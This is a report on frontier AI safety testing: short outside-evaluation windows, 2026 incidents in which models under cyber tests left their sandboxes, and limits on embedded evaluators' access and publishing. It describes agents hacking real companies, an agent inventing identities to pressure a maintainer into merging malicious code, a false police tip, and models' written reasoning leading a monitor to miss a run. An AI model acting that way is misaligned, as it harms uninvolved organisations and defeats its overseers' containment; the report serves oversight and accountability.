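In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time much further. According to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight people inside and outside OpenAI said they had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* puts the time at less than a week in some cases, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" in its title came from someone who was testing a model at the time.

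GPT-4's testing is a favorable baseline because OpenAI wasn't yet racing competitors. The company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. The extra time seems to have helped. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher who tested the model for OpenAI, told the Financial Times (2023) that its answers on cyberattacks became considerably safer while she worked on it.

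At least one customer in that early programme wanted more scrutiny. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an executive at Waymark, a company that used OpenAI's models, describes how he got access to GPT-4 in August 2022. He came to believe that OpenAI's work needed "intense scrutiny & credible oversight". According to the outline of a later podcast, Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, OpenAI removed him from the testing programme because of conversations he had had. This is only his account. He had a commercial interest in the product, but he didn't behave like the impatient technology chief in the invented example.

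When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the 2025 report, a spokesperson did not directly dispute it, but pointed to the company's safety practices and its newly updated Preparedness Framework. The update had reduced the framework's requirements. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. A critic said OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular purpose.

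A developer can keep reducing its testing without breaking its own rules by removing tests from its procedure, and an observer who only checks compliance will have nothing to report. Even insiders may find it hard to tell what the procedure is. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that it was never really clear what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

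### How long outside evaluators get

Some evaluators and developers publish dates, which are better evidence than anonymous recollections. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, compiles these dates from evaluators' reports and from system cards, which are developers' published documents about a model's tests. The compiler used an AI model for the research, checked only some of the results and advises readers to consult the originals. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model that may differ from the released version.

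| Model and release | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
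| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
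| | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that clearly comes close. METR first got a checkpoint on 10 July, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 20 business days later. METR's work took about three weeks, and it isn't clear whether METR had access until the release. The AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than the week or two it allows for even its lightest automated tests.

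The figures don't show a steady decline in testing time. METR had between six and twelve days with the two o1 models and a week with GPT-4.5, but two or three weeks with each of the next three OpenAI releases in the table. The first of those came out in the same month as the Financial Times report. The AI Security Institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week to three working days within five months. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". But many developers never disclose how long outsiders had, and those that gave very little time have less reason to do so.

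These windows also don't show how long the developer itself tested. OpenAI's staff can test earlier checkpoints for weeks before METR receives one. A short window for outsiders may mean that the whole process was rushed, or only that the developer involved them late. In either case, the release date limits the outsiders' time, and these figures show no sign that outsiders made the developer hurry.

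### What a week leaves out

The obvious casualty is the tuning of prompts and settings. Return to the invented hacking test, and suppose that the model solves 20 per cent of tasks with the first prompts that the evaluator tries and could solve 60 per cent with the best possible ones. Suppose also that each day of tuning closes a quarter of the remaining gap. After n days the model solves

60 − 40 × 0.75ⁿ per cent of the tasks.

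An evaluator with 20 business days might spend ten on tuning and the rest on setting up, running the scored tasks, reading logs and writing the report. The model would then score about 58 per cent. With five business days, the evaluator might tune for only two, and the model would score 37.5 per cent. If the developer had promised better safeguards for any model that scored above 50 per cent, only the longer test would trigger that promise. Real tuning is much less regular than this, but a rushed evaluator will tend to make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

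Short testing windows also favour existing tests over new ones. An evaluator can run ready-made tasks on a new model within days, but if the model behaves in a way those tasks weren't designed for, developing new experiments can take much longer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release, and a second one two days later. It declined to give any formal assessment because it expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop.

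Apollo refused to take the shortcut of running whatever tests it had and letting Anthropic publish a reassuring paragraph about them. The model still came out on schedule, without a finding from Apollo, so the refusal protected the integrity of Apollo's work more than it protected the public.

Developers also need time after a test to act on the results. The AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days, starting on 13 November 2025, and Anthropic released the model on 24 November. That left only a few days to fix a flaw, test the fix and check that it hadn't broken something else. An evaluator who reports a serious problem at that stage is in effect asking for a delay, which is much harder than asking for a repair. Someone who hopes to be invited back might well phrase the finding more gently, though no evaluator has publicly admitted to doing this.

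### Releases that waited

Developers do sometimes delay a product for safety reasons even when the delay costs them money. OpenAI launched GPT-4o without some of its multimedia features and told the Washington Post that it was holding them back to continue its safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that the company delayed the voice feature for further tests. So in the same launch, OpenAI rushed the main model's tests to meet a date but delayed a part of the product that it could more easily release later.

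OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it shelved a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Reuters reported the decision, citing the Wall Street Journal. This is the best evidence that developers don't always put launch dates first, since the company's own tests reportedly led to the decision. It is weaker evidence that staff usually follow procedure, because even a hurried test can find a serious enough problem, and the milder problems it misses never become news.

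Partners can add checks too. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing GPT-5 before its release, with more than 70 experts. As OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft was hardly independent, but it also planned to sell the model to its own customers and would have shared the embarrassment of any failure. Microsoft had skipped a joint review in 2022, but by the time of GPT-5 it was one of the more thorough outside testers on record.

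No public case shows an observer causing a shortcut, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Most outside evaluators have never watched a developer's staff at work. They send prompts to a model over the internet, and the staff know them only through an entry on the launch calendar and perhaps a few emails. If a customer did persuade an engineer to make a sixth attempt, the only record might be a log that no outsider sees. In the failures that outsiders were close enough to affect, they were mostly partners who helped to run the test. These include several failures in 2026 in which AI models got out of the test and into other organisations' systems.

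## Who was responsible when AI tests run with outside partners reached real systems?

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests that should have had no connection to the internet. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, supplied the test environment in each case. According to ComplexDiscovery, a technology news site, Irregular had raised $80 million the previous September at a reported valuation of $450 million.

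In these cases, a developer and its partner each controlled part of a test, and neither made sure that the test was isolated from real systems. They differ from failures that involve an observer, because the companies' accounts don't mention a visitor in the room or a client whom anyone wanted to impress.

### How Anthropic found four break-ins

Each of Anthropic's tests resembled the invented hacking test, with a flag hidden on a practice network. Irregular supplied the network and its fictional story, and Anthropic supplied the model and its instructions. Anthropic also switched off the filters that block hacking in its released models, to measure what the model could do.

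According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access. In two of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, the model had trouble reaching its practice target, looked elsewhere and found a real company. One of these companies lost login credentials, and the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In the remaining incident, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site automatically removed it about an hour later.

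The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Nobody noticed any of them until 23 July, when Anthropic began searching old transcripts because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It had identified the three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, said in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

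In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that was going to investigate the incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

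Anthropic discovered a break-in about seven months after it happened, because it had to collect its records for METR to read. Its own earlier search had missed the break-in, and METR had not yet examined anything.

### Who was meant to check?

Neither company has published a procedure for confirming that the environment was isolated before a run began, including who had to confirm it. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says that neither knew about the open connection. It concedes that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. No effective check held up the test until isolation was confirmed, either because nobody had written one or because somebody skipped it.

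Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* helps explain how the misunderstanding could have arisen. The company considers internet access necessary for some realistic tests, since real attackers use the internet. A developer therefore can't assume that an Irregular environment has no internet access unless someone has said so for that test. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup, which suggests that the old process left room for error.

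Irregular also says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which usually involves thousands of simulations on at least two models. It doesn't say who set that deadline or blame it for the open connection. But a team with so little time has an obvious reason to reuse an existing setup without inspecting it again.

The two companies give different accounts of how widespread the problem was. Irregular says it came from "a single evaluation scenario", in which its engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a real website. They normally check for such matches but missed this one. Anthropic says that its three July incidents each involved a different scenario, and only one involved a matching name. Irregular may have used "the issue" to mean only the matching-name incident, since it says its post focuses on that incident.

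The difference matters because an unlucky name would be a small mistake in one test, whereas an open connection in several scenarios points to a fault in how the companies prepared their tests. Anthropic's version is easier to believe because the company describes each scenario separately and has published the transcript of one run. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that nothing in Irregular's post is "falsifiable by an outside reader".

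Live monitoring, like checking the connection beforehand, might have prevented harm. Each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching could have had hours to stop it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published a month after its first disclosure, Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some risky evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It says its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

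Reviewing a sample of transcripts is a poor way to find something as rare as the three July incidents, which involved six runs out of 141,006. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of its sample, but if it reviewed a random 10 per cent of transcripts, the chance of picking at least one of the six runs would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. With a 1 per cent sample, it would be about 6 per cent. The reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the run with the malicious software because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the run as only a simulation.

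Irregular reasonably points out that monitoring is difficult, because ordinary security alarms respond to hacking and go off all the time in a hacking test. However, a test meant to have no internet access shouldn't produce any traffic to outside companies, so even a crude alarm for such traffic would have been useful. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

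Anthropic says that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is the right attitude for a company that decided to run an unreleased model without its usual filters. But in August it also wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor". This is true if it refers only to the defences around Anthropic's own systems, which the models never had to break through, but misleading if it suggests that Anthropic's choices didn't contribute. Anthropic chose to trust somebody else's configuration and to watch the results only lightly.

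Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many people in cybersecurity would see the failures as "sloppy". He said a mainstream security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and regulators. He was talking about developers, but his criticism applies at least as much to Irregular, which is a security company.

The models' behaviour has made it harder to assign blame. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real, and that some had behaved recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

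### What OpenAI, Meta and Google learned from Irregular

Anthropic's search also exposed failures at its rivals. Two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case. OpenAI said that its models had also been told they had no internet access, and that one broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI disclosed this on 4 August but didn't say when the test took place.

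Meta issued its statement a day later. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving Meta's model internet access. Irregular didn't dispute this and called the case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. Meta hasn't said publicly when the test took place, who discovered the breach, whether its staff had asked for proof that the environment was sealed, or whether they were watching the test. Without those facts, we can tell from its statement who made the first mistake, but not whether Meta did anything that might have caught it.

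Google's case stayed secret the longest. In May, a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test that Irregular ran. According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google confirmed the breaches publicly on 18 September, after the newspaper asked about them. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* adds that Google had informed the three companies and federal authorities. Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini.

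Google argued that it didn't need to tell the public because nobody was harmed, and compared the episode to a "bug bounty" programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays them to report what they find. But these three companies had given no such invitation. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also said its safety checks had worked as intended, since the model stopped each time before doing further damage. The model deserves some credit for stopping, but it had already entered the companies' systems, and Google apparently didn't know about it for at least two months.

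Irregular was slow to reveal the extent of the problem. On 7 August it declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), although it had already told Google. Its own account, published on 14 August, gives no total for the number of attacks, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until five weeks later.

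A partner may owe its customers confidentiality, and Irregular could hardly have announced Google's breach without Google's consent. But the public then depended on two companies to disclose the breach, and both had a commercial reason to keep quiet. This arrangement may also have delayed other developers who had reason to check their own tests.

### Two tests that failed without Irregular

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get information about the test they were taking. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* describes this as an internal OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI says the Irregular case and another involving the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) were separate from the Hugging Face incident. Neither account mentions a partner in the Hugging Face test, so OpenAI was probably responsible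 for all of it.

This environment was sealed, unlike Irregular's, but the agents found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get out. According to OpenAI's technical report (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI apparently had no partner to rely on here, yet it worked out only four days after the disclosure that its own agents were probably responsible.

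AISI, by contrast, had deliberately left internet access on. Its *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models over 122 runs, in which the agents had to solve a hacking challenge and could go online to download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

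AISI chose the network settings, ran the test and noticed the problem itself. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff saw unusual data leaving its systems, and they stopped every run within an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran. It also had not told the agents what they could and couldn't do online.

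AISI says it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic later replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. These results help explain why the old arrangement could have seemed safe, since an evaluator could have run the same setup many times on models less likely to attack without learning that it was dangerous.

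Anthropic and OpenAI had some part in the AISI case, since AISI could switch off their filters only because the companies trusted it as a tester. Once the filters were off, the companies depended on AISI to contain the models. OpenAI heard about the incident on 3 August, six days after AISI discovered it.

| Test | Who set up the environment | Who discovered the problem | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
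| Anthropic, four incidents | Irregular | Anthropic, from old transcripts | Up to about seven months |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI | Not public |
| Meta | Irregular | Not public | Not public |
| Google, three breaches | Irregular | Irregular told Google | At least two months |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents | About a week to trace |
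| AISI | AISI | AISI's security staff | Up to three days |

### What the companies changed

Anthropic resumed external cyber evaluations by 31 August, less than six weeks after it had stopped them. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that include checking the sandbox before each evaluation and monitoring the evaluation live. Anthropic says it follows the same practices. It also built software that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a person.

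AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation and stop conditions with outside testers. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems and is writing a paper on good practice. These are mostly the companies' own accounts of what they have done or plan to do, so it is too early to say how well the changes work.

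In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in which its models had done things they shouldn't have on other organisations' websites, such as sending the police a false tip about a murder. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Trump administration then told AI companies to notify the victims of such incidents and repair the damage. This instruction would cover Google's duty to the three companies, which Google says it had already met, but not its silence towards the public.

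### Did the partner weaken the checks?

The cases at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google are closer to one piece of evidence against partners than to four. All four developers had the same problem because they hired Irregular, which attributes the cases to the same underlying fault. But the cases show how one partner's flawed environment can affect every developer that uses it.

Anthropic's experience is the closest available comparison between tests with and without a partner. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found that models had exploited various sandbox configuration mistakes, but none had compromised an outside system. All four break-ins it reported happened in environments from Irregular. This suggests that Anthropic took better care of its own environments, although the internal tests may have differed in other ways, and it hasn't published how many there were.

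The comparison also can't separate the effect of using any outside partner from that of using this particular one. Other outside evaluators test models without known incidents of this kind. METR (2026), for example, said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its evaluations. This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic's first search missed a case.

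Partners in general can't be blamed for the lack of live monitoring, since AISI also lacked it in a test it ran by itself. Removing Irregular would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either. Developers and evaluators both underestimated what the models would do, so their checks were too weak whether or not they shared the work.

But Irregular's involvement probably contributed to the weak checks at Anthropic. It separated the people who told the model it had no internet access from the people who controlled the connection, so neither group had to notice the contradiction. Anthropic's admission that it had neglected third-party evaluations in particular also supports this. It fits the familiar pattern in which people check less carefully because they think somebody else is checking, though no published account shows what staff at either company believed. There is too little public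 evidence to make even this tentative judgement about Meta and Google.

METR may be able to find out more. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The terms Anthropic has described don't mention Irregular's employees, so METR could hear only Anthropic's account of the misunderstanding. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it came from a separate investigation, into how the company uses AI in its research.

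## What can evaluators inside AI companies see, say and publish?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman said that day that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with that access could catch the sixth attempt at task 17 in the invented hacking test, but only if her contract gave her the plan and the logs, the engineer felt free to answer her questions, and she had the right to publish her findings. OpenAI's first contracts, announced two months later, restrict all of these.

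### Anthropic hires a business partner

Amodei made his pledge in an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). A few days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

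Within a week, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic expects them to verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments", which would presumably include its test procedures. But it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it.

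Faculty's parent company, Accenture, already did a lot of business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models, according to Anthropic (2025). Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

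On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with those companies, and its pay should not depend on its findings.

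Accenture clearly fails the condition about other business. Faculty won't necessarily soften its reports, since Accenture also sells to companies that want to know whether Claude is safe, and a discredited report would hurt Accenture. But a Faculty evaluator who found something damaging would put at risk both her own contract and the work of thousands of colleagues who earn their living from Claude.

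The condition on pay is much easier to meet. One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had paid some outside consultants but never made payment depend on what they found. OpenAI has the same policy. In Gujarat, however, honest auditors risked losing their next contract, and a rule against tying pay to findings doesn't remove that risk.

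The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that either company may work with others, and that Anthropic was also talking to nonprofits that would use their own money. One was METR, which takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Refusing a developer's money only partly addresses this objection, because evaluators and developers recruit from the same small field.

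### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had tested OpenAI's models before. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

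| Assessor | Main question | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Agreed claims, models and periods; only staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests missed? | One training run; terms of a second, broader assessment not settled |
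| Transluce | Are the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training good enough? | Selected models and evaluations; no public results on internal-only models |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it deceives people.)

Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and the two organisations plan about eight more weeks in early 2027. These periods are far longer than the days or few weeks outside evaluators usually get before a launch. None of this work seems tied to a particular release date, so the assessors should have less reason to rush.

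The access is still narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her remarks and OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

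METR had asked for more than it got. In October it proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models might misbehave, ideally with about as much access to code and computing systems as an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement was "less expansive", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI has limited what METR can study more than how it can study it, since METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the agreed training run.

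The newsletter thezvi, which quotes much of OpenAI's announcement, makes the more serious criticism that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That seems true of the pilots. Transluce's comes closest to doing so, since Transluce will read OpenAI's evaluations and many transcripts of earlier runs. If those included the hacking test, Transluce might notice a sixth attempt at task 17, but it would need the approved plan to know that the limit was five. The follow-up in 2027 could help more, because Transluce hopes to study how evaluation results affect release decisions.

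### What each kind of access lets an evaluator verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* separates access to a model from access to the company's records. Each kind of access can be subdivided, since an evaluator may get a model with its safeguards switched off, or a record of its reasoning, without getting the model itself. For example, METR (2026) reports that when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire.

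| What the evaluator can use | What she can verify | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary product, with its filters on | What a normal user can get the model to do | What it could do if someone got round the filters |
| A version without safeguards | The model's underlying abilities | Whether it is deliberately underperforming |
| The model's raw reasoning | Whether it wrote about being tested or planned to hide something | Reasoning that it didn't write down |
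| Training records and earlier checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared, and whether training rewarded it | What staff knew and did about it |
| The model's internal workings | Whether its internal signals fit its answers | Whether staff tested it as approved |
| Plans, logs and conversations with staff | Whether staff followed the procedure, and their reasons if they didn't | Whatever nobody recorded or mentioned |

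The rows list different kinds of access, not successive levels. Someone with only the plan and the logs could spot the sixth attempt in an afternoon, but inspecting every number inside the model would not reveal it. Surveys that record the deepest level of technical access are therefore a poor guide to whether outsiders can check procedure. In its questionnaire, for instance, the Future of Life Institute asks developers for the highest level they granted, on a scale that starts with the ordinary filtered model.

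*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify (summarized in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). The levels range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should hold up even against a developer trying to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's pilots are probably near the bottom of the scale, because they are temporary and OpenAI selects most of the material.

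An evaluator's chance of finding a problem depends heavily on who selects the records she reads. Suppose staff took a shortcut in five of 100 test runs, and she has time to read the records of 20. If she draws the 20 at random, she has about a 68 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five. If the developer chooses them, her chance could be anything from zero to certainty, and she can't calculate it. Even an honest developer could give her a misleading selection by handing over the tidiest records because they are the easiest to find.

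Something similar happened when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have written their report from an incomplete record. They also had too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

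### Who decides what the evaluators may publish?

OpenAI used to have final approval over what outside assessors published about its models. In November 2025 it said it reviewed and approved their publications to protect confidential information and check accuracy. The contract excerpts it published with that statement are more restrictive than the statement suggests. They define an unreleased model's outputs, and any work the evaluator produced by using the model, as OpenAI's confidential information. An evaluator who tested a model before its release therefore couldn't publish her own results without written permission. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it.

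In a pilot in the summer of 2026, outside evaluators could see more than they could publish. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so.

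Readers can't tell how far to trust a report if they don't know whether anything is missing from it. Suppose a summary includes the claim that OpenAI's monitors caught most of the misbehaviour in a test, but the company removed the paragraph on what the monitors missed. Readers will take the claim as the whole finding unless they know about the removal, in which case they will treat it with caution.

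In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and that as late as 5 October both wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. That exception could apply to Faculty, its first choice, though Anthropic didn't say so. Readers have also had the least chance to judge the independence of new evaluators.

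OpenAI said it would redact confidential information from reports but did not want the right to approve their full text. Evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. OpenAI called this its standard practice, although the summer pilot had not followed it.

The November agreements mostly match what OpenAI told Reuters. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo's terms also say that OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful but weak on its own, because an embarrassing fact about a secret system is usually confidential too. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a developer considers crucial intellectual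 property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

Transluce's agreement contains a bigger restriction. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it.

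Developers can influence a report even when no contract clause gives them the right to. METR and Redwood said that, after feedback from OpenAI, they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Their disclosure is to their credit, and it is the clearest public evidence that evaluators take a developer's goodwill into account when they write.

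### Watching the watchers

One of Reuters' sources described a proposal to have the developers' employees observe embedded evaluators as they work. The source also said the companies were discussing barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The replies Reuters published from Anthropic and OpenAI addressed control over reports but not these two ideas.

A developer has fair reasons to want an employee to sit with an outside evaluator. An evaluator looking for one log file may come across the design of the next model, and an employee who knows the system can take her straight to the file. But being watched could change how she works. She might avoid a search that looks like an accusation, or put it off until she can justify it better. An engineer with doubts about a test would also find it harder to mention them while a coworker sat beside the evaluator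 taking notes.

Nobody has published a comparison of escorted and unescorted evaluators. METR and Redwood worked with an escort in the summer pilot and still found serious flaws, so escorted work can still be useful. However, they were testing software, which behaves the same way whoever is in the room. An escort would probably do more harm when evaluators are checking whether staff followed a procedure, because much of that evidence comes from conversation.

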